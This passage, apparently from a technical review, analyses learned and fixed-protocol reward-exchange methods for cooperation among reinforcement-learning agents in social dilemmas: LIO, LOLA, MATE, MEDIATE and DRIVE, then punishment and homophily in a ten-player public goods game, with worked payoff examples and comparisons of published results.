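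The proof assumes that both agents use LIO and know the exact gradients. Each policy is a single probability, so neither agent can respond to the other's previous move. The proof also omits the penalty for giving rewards, so nothing pushes η_C down.

The experiment relaxed some of these assumptions. Two LIO agents with neural networks trained for 60,000 episodes of five rounds. They could see the last round's moves and had to estimate their gradients from play. Over 20 runs, their combined reward came close to the -2 of mutual cooperation. But Yang and colleagues set the charge to zero here too, so the experiment doesn't test the assumption the proof depends on most. The result also requires both players to use LIO. When paired with a naive learner, a LIO agent rewards the learner for cooperating but defects itself.

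### Charging for gifts

When Yang and colleagues penalise giving, they apply the penalty to the incentive function rather than the policy, because the policy doesn't choose the gifts. In standard learners with a give action, the policy does choose them, and the penalty is subtracted from its reward.

Whether a LIO agent's policy is penalised for the rewards the agent gives matters in games with many steps. At any one step, those rewards depend on what the agent observes and what the others do, not on its own action. But its actions affect what it observes later, and so what it gives later. If its policy were penalised for giving, the agent could learn to avoid situations in which its incentive function gives rewards, and those are mostly situations in which somebody is cooperating.

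The drawback is that the recipient gains reward that is never deducted from the reward the giver's policy learns from. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) object in *D3C* that nobody has explained where the extra reward comes from.

Yang and colleagues found that the charge, weighted by w, starts pushing incentives towards zero as soon as training begins, before either side has learned what the incentives do. If w is too large, the agents end up giving no incentives.

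In the worked example, suppose w is 1, so that the incentive function's objective falls by 1 for every 1 the first player gives. Raising η_C by one unit still gains the first player 2δ, or 0.2, by changing the second player's next policy. But the second player currently cooperates half the time, so the extra unit also lowers the objective by 0.5 on average, and the first player would lower η_C. It would raise η_C only while the second player cooperated less than 20% of the time.

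LIO underestimates the benefit of giving rewards because it looks only one update ahead. A recipient that has become more likely to cooperate normally stays that way for a while, so the giver benefits in many later episodes, but LIO counts only the next one. The slower the recipient learns, the smaller the benefit LIO counts, while the penalty for giving rewards stays the same. A very small w partly makes up for this. Yang and colleagues suggest following the recipient through several updates with the incentive function held fixed, and list this as an open problem along with finding a weight that adapts during training.

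Escape Room is not a clear exception, even though w was 1 there, because a weight of 1 doesn't mean that a unit given away counted as much as a unit earned. The LIO agents were charged for their gifts, but the charge had its own optimiser, Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Multiplying the whole charge by a constant therefore makes almost no difference. The learning rate matters instead, and it was 0.0001 for the charge and 0.001 for the benefit.

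### Influencing others without paying them

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known earlier method, LOLA. A LOLA agent influences the other agent's learning through its ordinary actions and has no way to reward it directly.

Let V_1 and V_2 be the two players' expected returns, and let ∇_1 and ∇_2 denote gradients with respect to each player's policy parameters. A naive learner changes its parameters by δ∇_1V_1. A LOLA agent changes them by

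δ∇_1V_1 + δε(∇_1∇_2V_2)(∇_2V_1)

where ε is the step size that it assumes the other player uses. The factor ∇_2V_1 measures how much the first player gains from a change in the second player's policy, just as in LIO. The factor ∇_1∇_2V_2 measures how far the first player's own policy can redirect the second player's learning.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, that last factor is zero. The second player's expected payoff is -2 + 2c - q, so its slope in q is -1 whatever c is. The first player's actions can't make defection less attractive, so the LOLA agent learns exactly like a naive one. LIO works even here because a payment changes the slope directly.

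LOLA therefore needs repeated play. Foerster and colleagues tested it on the same payoffs, with policies that could depend on the last round. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, naive learners averaged -1.98 per round, close to mutual defection, while LOLA agents averaged -1.06. Most LOLA pairs had learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, the average fell to -1.17. Yang and colleagues compared LIO with these published figures and found that it did about as well as the estimated version of LOLA and nearly as well as the exact one, so the ability to reward the other player brought no clear advantage in this game.

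The two methods also differ in how well their assumptions fit a population of identical agents. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. Foerster and colleagues tried to correct this with a second-order agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA. Paired with an ordinary LOLA agent, it got -1.17 and its partner got -1.14, whereas two ordinary LOLA agents got -1.04 each.

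A LIO agent assumes that the recipient's policy follows an ordinary policy gradient. That is true of every other LIO agent, because all the shaping happens in the incentive function and the policy learns in the usual way. A population of LIO agents therefore satisfies LIO's assumption about learning, at least within each round. (The giver still ignores the fact that the others' incentive functions are changing too.)

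### Escape Room with two, three and five players

Each agent in Escape Room sees where everyone is and chooses among the starting point, the lever and the door. An episode ends when an agent gets out or after five steps. The agents reveal their moves before the incentive functions compute rewards, so each reward can depend on what its recipient has just done.

Yang and colleagues tested two players with one needed at the lever, and three players with two needed, with 20 runs of each method. The best possible combined rewards are 9 and 8, and LIO came close to both. It also reached the best joint result with five players and three needed at the lever.

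Agents that ended up at the lever had received incentives for pulling it and almost none for other actions, while those that ended up at the door received almost none at all. All the agents started with the same design and abilities, so they had learned for themselves who would reward whom.

Ordinary policy-gradient learners either stayed where they were or rushed for the door, and their combined reward was negative. Yang and colleagues equipped other learners with a give action, which let them give either a fixed amount (2, 1.5 or 1.1) or any amount up to 2. These learners succeeded in only some runs, and LOLA agents with the same give actions were no more reliable. In the asymmetric version of the game, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner found the solution in 2 of 20 runs.

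These comparisons fit the explanation from delay, but they didn't treat the two kinds of agent equally. Each gift from a learner with a give action reduced the reward that trained its policy by the gift's full value. LIO's gifts didn't reduce its policy's reward, and were penalised only in the training of its incentive function, which used a slower optimiser. Some of LIO's advantage may have come from this difference. A run that penalised giving in the same way for both kinds of agent would show how much.

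### What the giver has to know

The giver needs the recipient's policy parameters to compute the gradient. These are available in a simulation where one experimenter runs all the agents, but agents with different owners are unlikely to share them. Gemp and colleagues also argue that this requirement makes LIO hard to scale and decentralise.

Yang and colleagues anticipated the objection and included a decentralised version of their method. At the end of each episode, the giver fits a model of the recipient's policy to the recipient's observations and actions, choosing the parameters that make those actions most likely. The giver then uses this model to simulate the recipient's update, and differentiates through the simulation. The decentralised version solved Escape Room with two and three players, but learned more slowly.

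The giver no longer needs the recipient's parameters, but it still needs to know the recipient's observations and rewards, and that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent needs this information anyway to give incentives rationally. That seems right for actions, since an agent can't reward cooperation without seeing it, but it is less convincing for rewards. In the worked example, an agent could try a few different incentives, watch the response, and learn that cooperating lowers the other player's payoff by about 1, without ever seeing that player's payoffs.

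A policy is also easy to estimate in Escape Room, because the game has three positions and at most five steps. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a larger game, the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them. Many different parameter settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't tell from observation which setting the other has, and errors in its estimate carry over into the gradient. LIO's gradient depends on the same kind of estimate and could be wrong for the same reason.

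### Does Cleanup need incentives at all?

Yang and colleagues ran their largest experiments in Cleanup, with two agents on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares. The larger map had slower-growing apples and tolerated less waste. On both maps, every agent saw the whole map and always faced upwards, so it had to leave the apples and go to the river to clean it. In five runs on each map, LIO agents collected far more than inequity-averse agents and ordinary actor-critic learners (policy-gradient learners that also estimate future reward), whether or not the actor-critic learners had actions for giving reward. LIO agents approached the score of a central controller trained on the combined reward.

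Yang and colleagues tested what the incentive function had learned by pairing the agent that specialised in collecting apples with three scripted partners at intervals during training. One partner cleaned the river, one fired the beam but missed the waste, and one only moved around in the river. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the agent gave clearly more reward for successful cleaning than for missed shots. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded missed shots too, probably because its actual training partner no longer missed, so training no longer included examples of the difference. An incentive function trained with one partner can therefore lose distinctions it would need with another.

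In Cleanup, the incentive function's only information about the other agents' actions was which of them had fired the cleaning beam. It still had to learn whether and when to reward this, but the designers had already picked out the action that mattered.

The more serious doubt is about the ordinary learners. Gemp and colleagues ran a standard actor-critic in the same restricted version of Cleanup and, contrary to the original report, found that it reached the maximum combined reward. Their own method, in which agents learn to mix one another's rewards into their own, came close. They didn't rerun LIO, because it needs access to every agent's policy and their software kept the agents separate. Instead, they compared their converged scores with LIO's published curve and concluded that this version of the game doesn't distinguish between the methods.

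It is unclear why the two actor-critics performed so differently. Gemp and colleagues used a different implementation with default settings, which included a much weaker bonus for random behaviour. Its coefficient was 0.003, while Yang and colleagues had used 0.1 for all their methods. The weaker bonus might explain the difference, but nobody seems to have varied the bonus alone. The original results already contained a hint that the dilemma was mild, because the ordinary learners did learn to clean and lost out mainly by then competing for the apples.

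If selfish learners can do well without incentives, LIO's high score in this game is weak evidence that incentives were needed. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* reports a better test, a harder version of Cleanup with four agents on an 8 by 8 map. It removed the beam, so an agent had to walk onto waste to clear it. Ordinary actor-critic learners made hardly any progress, and LIO did poorly too. LIO also did poorly in the Coin Game and in many-step versions of Stag Hunt and the snowdrift game, in which one agent gives up reward to clear a path that everyone uses.

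These results come from five runs per game by researchers proposing a rival method. LIO is sensitive to its ceiling on rewards and its charge for giving them, so it could easily have failed because it was poorly tuned. Still, LIO scored well in a version of Cleanup where selfish learners may need no help, and did badly in a harder one. Escape Room is better evidence for LIO because ordinary learners clearly fail there, but it is a very small game.

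### Recipients that can't say no

LIO recipients learn from every reward they get. This can leave an agent worse off, so it may have reason to refuse a reward even though rewards are never negative. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the agent at the lever could have scored 0 by never moving, but it ended with a negative average even after counting the rewards it was given. It had learned from early rewards to pull the lever, and as it explored less, it kept pulling even when the rewards no longer made up for what it lost by doing so.

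An agent that ignored incentives from the start would have avoided this, but it would also have missed profitable ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose which incentives to accept based on how the other agents behave. They leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

If recipients could refuse rewards, the giver's calculation would be more complicated, because the update formula would have to include the recipient's rule for accepting. The recipient would also have to work out what it was being rewarded for. *DIML* (2026) studies a related problem: how an outside observer can infer an unknown incentive rule from the behaviour of agents that are learning under it.

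### Giving up the learned incentive function

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) questions whether agents should learn a separate payment for each action, objecting that they would then have to specify a transfer for every combination of actions in every state. In Escape Room with five players, the other four can choose among 81 combinations of moves at each step. LIO's network can generalise across these combinations, and the computation needed for its gradient grows only linearly with the number of agents. But the network must still learn from experience which combinations to reward, and in Cleanup its designers had narrowed the choice for it. The 2025 paper instead studies agents that exchange shares of their rewards, and calculates how much they must exchange to resolve the dilemma.

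Altmann and colleagues remove the need for access to others' parameters more directly. Neighbouring agents tell each other about their rewards, and a fixed rule turns the differences into incentives. The agents therefore don't have to learn an incentive function, model how others learn, or predict what a reward will do to the recipient. However, every agent has to follow the same rule and report its rewards honestly.

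## Can agents exchange rewards by a fixed protocol?

A LIO agent has to learn how much reward to give. Several researchers, most of them at LMU Munich, have instead used exchange rules that a designer writes in advance. Every agent applies the rule after each step of the game and learns only its policy. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer et al., 2022) introduced the first of these protocols, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which all tokens have one fixed size. In a later protocol, MEDIATE, the agents work out the size among themselves. In DRIVE, agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the amount isn't fixed.

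### Requests and responses

In MATE, a payment is a token worth x, and x is the same for every agent. After each step, an agent tests whether its situation is improving. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe two versions of the test. The simpler one compares the latest reward with the average so far in the episode. The other uses the agent's value function V, a network that estimates the discounted reward still to come, and calculates

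r + γV(next) - V(now)

where r is the latest reward. The result is zero or more if the step went at least as well as the agent expected.

In the request phase, an agent whose environment reward passes the test sends a token to every neighbour, meaning every agent it can communicate with. In the response phase, each neighbour adds the token to its own environment reward and repeats the test. It answers with +x if it passes and with -x if it still fails. Each agent then learns from

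environment reward + largest request received + smallest response received

An agent therefore gains at most x from requests, however many neighbours send one. A single rejection reduces its reward by x, even if every other neighbour accepted. Phan and colleagues chose this rule over a sum because a sum would let a satisfied majority outweigh one exploited neighbour.

A MATE agent doesn't need to recognise cooperation, because it looks only at its own rewards. But this means it can't tell which neighbour helped it, so it rewards all of them.

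### How large the token must be

Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma have each cooperated about half the time and so expect -1.5 per round. If both cooperate, each gets -1, which is better than expected, so both send tokens and both accept. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 0 and sends a token, while the cooperator gets -3 and sends nothing. Even with a token of 1, the cooperator has only -2, which is still below -1.5, so it rejects the request. If both defect, each gets -2, which is worse than expected, so neither sends a token.

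| Outcome for a player | Game alone | With MATE | With x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R = -1 | R + 2x | 1 |
| Only this player cooperates | S = -3 | S + x | -2 |
| Only this player defects | T = 0 | T - x | -1 |
| Both defect | P = -2 | P | -2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T - x, or x ≥ (T - R)/3. Against a defector, the condition is S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P - S. Altmann and colleagues combine these into

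x ≥ max{P - S, (T - R)/3}

In the running example, the two terms are 1 and 1/3, so the token must be at least 1. With a token of exactly 1, a player facing a defector gets -2 whether it cooperates or defects. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting. This advantage is enough to move two learners towards cooperation as long as each still cooperates sometimes.

The table holds only while the players' expectations lie between the rewards for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The value function learns from rewards that include tokens, but the request test uses environment reward alone. If two players cooperate and each collects both tokens every round, they come to expect 1, so the -1 from the game fails the test and they stop sending requests until their expectations fall. If they defect until they expect -2, a reward of -2 passes the test, so for a while they reward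 each other for defecting. The condition on x is therefore a useful guide to the token size, but it doesn't establish what the players will end up learning.

### How MATE performed

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times with a token of 1. In a 150-round Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE with the value-function test did about as well as LIO and LOLA had in published results. Naive learners, two kinds of gifting and MATE with the simpler test all settled on mutual defection. Phan and colleagues say the simpler test failed because it ignores delayed effects. That makes sense for games like Harvest, but it seems less convincing for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent can tell immediately from each round's reward what its partner did.

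MATE with the value-function test also earned the highest total reward in the Coin Game with two and four agents. In Harvest with six agents, even naive learners did as well as MATE. With twelve agents, returns under LIO, gifting and naive learning rose and then fell as agents tagged one another to take the apples, while MATE's returns stayed high.

Kölle and colleagues found that the value-function test also worked better than the simpler test with their simulated quantum learners. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs using the value-function test cooperated in over 87% of rounds, while pairs using the simpler test cooperated only moderately.

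The token size mattered much more in some games than in others. Phan and colleagues tried tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In four-agent Coin, only a token of 1 worked well. With larger tokens, one agent often rewarded all the others for staying away and collected the coins itself. In twelve-agent Harvest, tokens from 0.5 to 2 worked. At 4, agents with neighbours could earn more by rewarding one another for doing nothing than by picking apples.

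The payoff table shows how an oversized token weakens the penalty. A lone cooperator with -3 and a token of 2 has -1, which beats an expectation of -1.5, so it accepts. The defector then gains 2 instead of losing 2. (In this game cooperation still pays more, because two cooperators get 3 each.)

### Agreeing on the token

In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) first measured what happens when agents use different token values. In the two-player Coin Game, pairs cooperated most when both agents used 1 or both used 2, and less when one used 1 and the other 2. Larger gaps reduced cooperation further, because the agent with the bigger token had more influence over the other. MATE agents therefore need to share the same token value as well as the same learning rule.

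MEDIATE (Mutually Endorsed Distributed Incentive Acknowledgment Token Exchange) keeps MATE's requests and responses but makes the token adjustable. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1. After every ten episodes it takes the median of its average value estimates, one average per episode, and changes its token by

0.1 × (new median - old median) / old median × |lowest reward seen so far|

A token that would fall below zero becomes zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the lowest reward is -3, a drop in the median from -30 to -33 raises the token by 0.1 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.03. The relative change in the median doesn't depend on the units of reward, but the last factor does, so dividing all rewards by ten also divides each change in the token by ten. However, adding a constant to all rewards would distort both the relative change and the last factor.

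The agents then average their tokens without revealing them, using additive secret sharing. For example, one agent has a token of 0.8 and the other has 1.2. The first splits 0.8 into 0.5, which it keeps, and 0.3, which it sends. The second keeps 2.0 and sends -0.8. Each adds what it kept to what it received, which gives totals of -0.3 and 2.3. They exchange these totals and average them to get 1.0. With only two agents, each can work out the other's token from the average, so the method protects privacy only in larger groups.

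In the synchronised version, each agent replaces its own token with the average before the next adjustment. In the isolated version, each agent uses the average for exchanges but keeps adjusting its own token separately. Altmann, Winter and colleagues also tested agents that adjusted their own tokens and never averaged them. The table gives final results over eight runs. For the Coin Game, it shows the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour, which would be 0.50 with two agents and 0.17 with six if the agents ignored colour.

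| Method | Coin, 2 agents, rewards divided by 10 | Coin, 6 agents | Harvest, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Own tokens, no averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| Budget gifting | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1,232 |
| Zero-sum gifting | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,230 |
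| Naive learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

The six-agent Coin Game gives the best evidence that agreement matters. Without averaging, self-adjusted tokens barely improved on naive learning. The versions with averaging did far better, though their results varied widely between runs. In Harvest, naive learners beat MATE and one version of MEDIATE, so this version of the game provides little evidence about the value of incentives. It isn't clear why MATE did so much better in Phan and colleagues' Harvest. The penalty per time step differs between the two papers (0.1 and 0.01), but neither tests whether that matters.

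Kölle and colleagues saw mutual cooperation in 73% to 83% of rounds with self-adjusting tokens, which settled near 0.7. A fixed token of 1 did slightly better, so automatic adjustment is a disadvantage when someone has already found a good value. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, adapt the token differently, by having agents share their improvement signals and penalise themselves for inequality. They report that this method learned faster than MATE in a four-agent environment.

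### Exchanging differences instead of tokens

In DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), the reward itself serves as the request. An agent that passes the value-function test sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current epoch (a training period of several episodes) and sends back the difference, Δ. The requester adds Δ to its reward and the neighbour subtracts Δ from its own, so if the requester did better than the neighbour usually does, reward passes from the requester to the neighbour. With several neighbours, the rule is

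own reward - smallest Δ sent + smallest Δ received

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one player has defected against a cooperator for so long that the cooperator's average reward has fallen to -3. The defector sends 0 and gets back Δ = -3 - 0 = -3. It ends up with -3, and the cooperator gets -3 + 3 = 0. The exchange has swapped the defector's payoff T with the cooperator's payoff S, while mutual cooperation still pays -1 and mutual defection -2. Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the other player does, and Altmann and colleagues conclude from this swap that cooperation is a dominant strategy.

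The conclusion depends on their claim that an average of -3 is the worst case. A lone defector gets its own reward plus the cooperator's average minus that same reward, which equals the cooperator's average.

| Lone cooperator's average so far | Defector gets | Cooperator gets | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | -3 | 0 | 2 |
| -1.5 | -1.5 | -1.5 | 0.5 |
| -1 | -1 | -2 | 0 |

After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a first defection brings the victim's average reward to about -1.02. The defector receives the same amount, barely less than the -1 it would have got by cooperating. If the victim's average is above -1, perhaps because it exploited its partner earlier, defecting against it earns more reward than cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky round wouldn't cause a large transfer, but as a result DRIVE barely penalises an occasional defection.

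They also state that the mechanism doesn't guarantee that learning converges. It changes which action is best for each player, but the learners still have to find that action while their partners' policies and averages keep changing.

### What happens when rewards are rescaled

The stronger theoretical claim for DRIVE is that the agents' policy updates stay the same when every reward r becomes cr + b, where c is positive and both c and b are the same for all agents throughout an epoch. Each difference Δ becomes cΔ, because b cancels, and an agent's reward after the exchange, u, becomes cu + b. The agents then normalise their returns in each epoch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which removes c and b.

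MATE lacks this property. If the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma grow tenfold, the smallest adequate token grows from 1 to 10. Shrinking the rewards can cause trouble too. A token of 1 then easily meets the condition, but a token that is too large makes an exploited agent accept almost any request. Altmann and colleagues estimate that the two-player Coin Game resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 0.5, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = -0.5, so the condition requires a token of 0.5, or 0.05 when rewards are divided by ten. With those smaller rewards, a token of 1 was twenty times the required size, and MATE's agents still picked up the wrong colour nearly a third of the time.

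DRIVE's invariance depends on all rewards changing together. Suppose one player's rewards are ten times the other's, so that mutual cooperation gives them -10 and -1. If both send requests, and each player's average reward equals its latest reward, the first player ends up with 8 and the second with -19. The protocol treats a difference in units as if one player were exploiting the other. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that MATE also assumes a common unit of reward, and they suggest that agents with different values would need a way to convert between them.

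Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, using 20 runs of 4,000 epochs. With unchanged rewards, DRIVE was about as cooperative as MATE, slightly more so in four-agent Coin and slightly less so in Harvest. They then multiplied the rewards by a factor that changed during training. The factor rose steadily from 1 to about 5 under one schedule, decayed to about 2% under another, and climbed in steps from 10 under a third. A fourth schedule made the rewards oscillate while fading, with a small constant added.

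DRIVE's learning curves hardly changed under the first three schedules. They dipped under the fourth when the rewards nearly vanished, then recovered. MATE agents cooperated much less in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and sometimes did worse than naive learning. LIO's performance deteriorated in every game except four-agent Coin.

LIO failed partly because Altmann and colleagues capped its incentives at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by the current factor. Under the steadily rising schedule, the factor passes 3 halfway through training, and after that no incentive LIO can give is large enough to offset the loss. Under the stepped schedule, the cap is too low from the start. The test shows that a fixed cap can fail as rewards grow, but not how LIO would do if the cap rose with them.

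Inequity aversion was even less likely to succeed, because its weight on being ahead was 0.05, far below the 1/3 needed to remove the greed from the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What if an agent doesn't comply?

Under these protocols, an agent is supposed to send requests when its test is met, answer honestly, and learn from the penalties it receives. Nothing outside the agent enforces this, because each agent calculates its own final reward.

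Phan and colleagues tested three versions of a non-compliant agent, each alone among MATE agents. The first ignored the protocol. The second sent no requests, and so received no responses, but still answered its neighbours and kept their tokens. The third sent requests but ignored the responses. In four-agent Coin, all three lowered the group's total reward, the first by the most, but the group still did better than naive learners. In twelve-agent Harvest, where agents communicated only with nearby agents, the group's total reward did not fall.

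The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest why complete withdrawal is worse for cooperation. Suppose the token is worth 1 and the partner cooperates. An agent that only stops sending requests gets 0 if it defects. If it cooperates, it gets -1 plus its partner's token, which is also 0, so it gains nothing by defecting. An agent outside the protocol gets no token, so it still gains 1 by defecting. The experiment measured cooperation across the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the non-compliant agent itself benefited.

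(Lost messages did limited harm. In Coin, cooperation fell once each message had a 10% chance of failing, but even at 80% MATE did better than naive learning. Harvest showed little loss up to 40%.)

Altmann and colleagues analyse non-compliance with DRIVE but report no experiment on it. They argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by withholding requests, because it gives up the benefits of mutual exchange. But their own two-player analysis implies that such an agent can receive compensation for being exploited without ever paying it. When the agent defects and sends no request, it keeps T and its victim keeps S. When its partner defects against it, it can still answer the partner's request and collect compensation.

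Altmann and colleagues recognise that their protocol cannot penalise this agent. They show that a defector loses reward only if it sends requests and at least one neighbour answers honestly. Every agent therefore needs an honest neighbour, and in a fully connected group one honest responder can be enough to penalise a defector that sends requests.

False answers are harder to contain. DRIVE uses the smallest Δ, so a neighbour that falsely reports a very low one determines the penalty by itself. If ten neighbours honestly answer 0 and another answers -10, the requester loses 10. A falsely high report can't protect a defector if its victim answers honestly. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the mechanism still works if most responses are truthful, but an honest majority doesn't protect against falsely low reports. A dishonest agent could use them to train its neighbours out of any behaviour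 it disliked, including cooperation with others.

MEDIATE also lets an agent cheat by entering a false token into the average. In a group of N agents, overstating a token by 1 raises everyone's token by 1/N, and the secret sharing that protects honest agents also hides which agent did it. Altmann, Winter and colleagues expect their protocol to be robust to defectors, but they did not test it against any.

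## Who pays for the incentives, and does the cooperation last?

An agent can weaken a system of incentives without lying or breaking any rule, by leaving the payments to others. Suppose two players each gain 2 when a third cooperates, and a single payment of 1.5 is enough to persuade it. If one player pays, it nets 0.5 and the other gains 2. Each would rather pay than lose the cooperation, but would prefer that the other pay. In a large group, where one agent's payment makes little difference, an agent may do best by never paying.

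Second-order free-riders benefit from the cooperation that others' incentives produce, without giving up any of their own reward to provide incentives. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how they undo cooperation in two steps. Cooperators that don't punish defectors do better than those that punish, and gradually displace them. Once few punishers remain, defectors again do better than cooperators. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, argue that this is why cooperation rises and collapses among agents that learn to reward or punish one another, including agents that use gifting or LIO.

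### A public good with ten players

Their analysis starts with a one-move game for ten players. A contributor gives up 1 and adds 3 to a common pool, which all participants share equally. A defector takes its share without contributing. A nonparticipant stays out and gets 1 whatever the others do. A punisher contributes and also gives up 0.035 for each defector to make that defector lose 0.2. The table shows what the tenth player would get from each choice.

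| The other nine | Contribute | Defect | Stay out | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 2 | 2.7 | 1 | 2 |
| All defect | -0.7 | 0 | 1 | -1.015 |
| All stay out | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All punish | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Eight punish, one defects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.665 |

Without punishers, the best choice cycles. A player scores more by defecting when everyone else contributes, by staying out when everyone else defects, and by contributing when everyone else stays out, because a lone contributor keeps the whole 3 that it adds to the pool. Dong and colleagues trained ordinary policy-gradient learners on this version, and in all three runs the share of cooperators kept rising and falling.

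Punishers can break the cycle by making defection worse than contributing. When all ten players take part, a player that contributes 1 gets back only 0.3, for a net loss of 0.7. Each punisher takes 0.2 from a defector, so four punishers among the other nine take 0.8, which is more than the defector saves by not contributing.

### How fast do punishers lose ground?

A punisher earns less than a plain contributor whenever anybody defects. Let θ_j,D be the probability that player j defects, k the cost of punishing (0.35) and n the number of players. Dong and colleagues calculate how much player i's expected payoff rises with its probability of punishing, and subtract the same quantity for contributing. The difference is

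-(k/n) Σ_j θ_j,D

where the sum runs over the other players. If each of them defects 20% of the time, the difference is -0.063, and learning shifts player i from punishing to plain contributing. Dong and colleagues conclude that no starting point leads to lasting cooperation.

Their equations seem to support a weaker conclusion. Suppose every player punishes 90% of the time, contributes 5% and defects 5%. Defecting then earns 0.92 less than contributing, while punishing earns only 0.016 less. Learning therefore eliminates defection long before it reduces punishing much. Once defection is gone, the sum above is zero, punishing and contributing earn the same, and the players stay at a mixture in which everybody contributes and most would punish a defector.

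Continued exploration can destroy such a mixture. If players keep defecting now and then by accident, punishers keep losing a little reward, and punishing slowly becomes rarer. Eventually fewer than four of any player's nine partners punish, and defecting earns more than cooperating. Second-order free-riding therefore makes cooperation fragile in this game, but how long cooperation lasts depends on how often the agents explore.

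The calculation also treats the other players' policies as fixed, so it leaves out any benefit a punisher gets from teaching a defector to contribute. LIO includes this effect. Dong and colleagues try to include it in a variant without nonparticipants, where contributing and punishing are separate choices, and find that the result depends on how fast the others learn. With their payoffs and a learning step of 0.1, a small increase in one player's probability of punishing raises each other player's probability of contributing by 0.02 times that increase. Per unit of increase, the punisher gains 0.006 from the added contributions and loses 0.035 times the probability that the other player defects. Punishing therefore gives the punisher a net gain if the others defect less than about 17% of the time. The proof that punishers lose ground covers naive learners, and experiments would have to test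 whether it extends to agents like LIO's.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

One remedy is to also punish players who contribute but leave the punishing to others. In another version of the game, punishers also give up 0.035 to take 0.2 from each of these players. If five of the other nine players punish and four only contribute, the tenth gets 1.86 by punishing, 1.7 by defecting and 1 by only contributing. If four punish and five only contribute, the tenth gets 1.825 by punishing but 1.9 by defecting.

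Punishing is now stable once enough players do it. Dong and colleagues find a "safe region" of starting policies near universal punishment from which the population reaches lasting cooperation. Of the three runs they plot, one reached this region and two ended up circling as before.

The remedy works partly because the game leaves out the strategy of punishing defectors but sparing contributors. With five punishers and four contributors, a player using that strategy would score 0.14 higher than one that punished both, and nobody would punish it for that. If the game included the strategy, players could free-ride by leaving the punishment of contributors to others, and adding a punishment for that would create the same opportunity again.

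*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that people don't seem to make much use of higher-order punishment. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, letting players punish non-punishers made no significant difference to cooperation in a game with ordinary peer punishment. In another treatment, it raised cooperation but reduced efficiency. Free-riding on punishment may also be a milder problem among people, since Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) found in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* that those inclined to free-ride on contributions don't do the same with punishment.

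### Homophily in the one-move game

Dong and colleagues prefer homophily, a term from sociology for people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. They use it to mean that agents that act alike should also give incentives alike. Contributors and punishers act alike, since both contribute, so the modified learning rule moves each player towards whichever of the two is more common among the others. The difference between punishing and contributing becomes

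-(k/n) Σ_j θ_j,D ± 2λ min(θ_i,C, θ_i,P)

where θ_i,C and θ_i,P are player i's probabilities of contributing and punishing, and λ, set to 0.2, is the strength of the push. The sign is plus if the others punish more often than they contribute, and minus if they contribute more often.

Homophily strengthens whichever habit is already in the majority. Suppose everyone punishes 60% of the time, contributes 20% and defects 20%. The first term is still -0.063, but the second is +0.08, so punishing becomes more common. If everyone instead punishes 20% of the time and contributes 60%, the second term is -0.08, and punishing disappears faster than it would without homophily.

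The safe region returns and is larger than the one created by punishing non-punishers. It grows with λ but levels off at about 40% of all possible starting policies. A population that starts outside it still never reaches stable cooperation, and in some cases cycles forever.

### Learning whom to reward in Cleanup and Harvest

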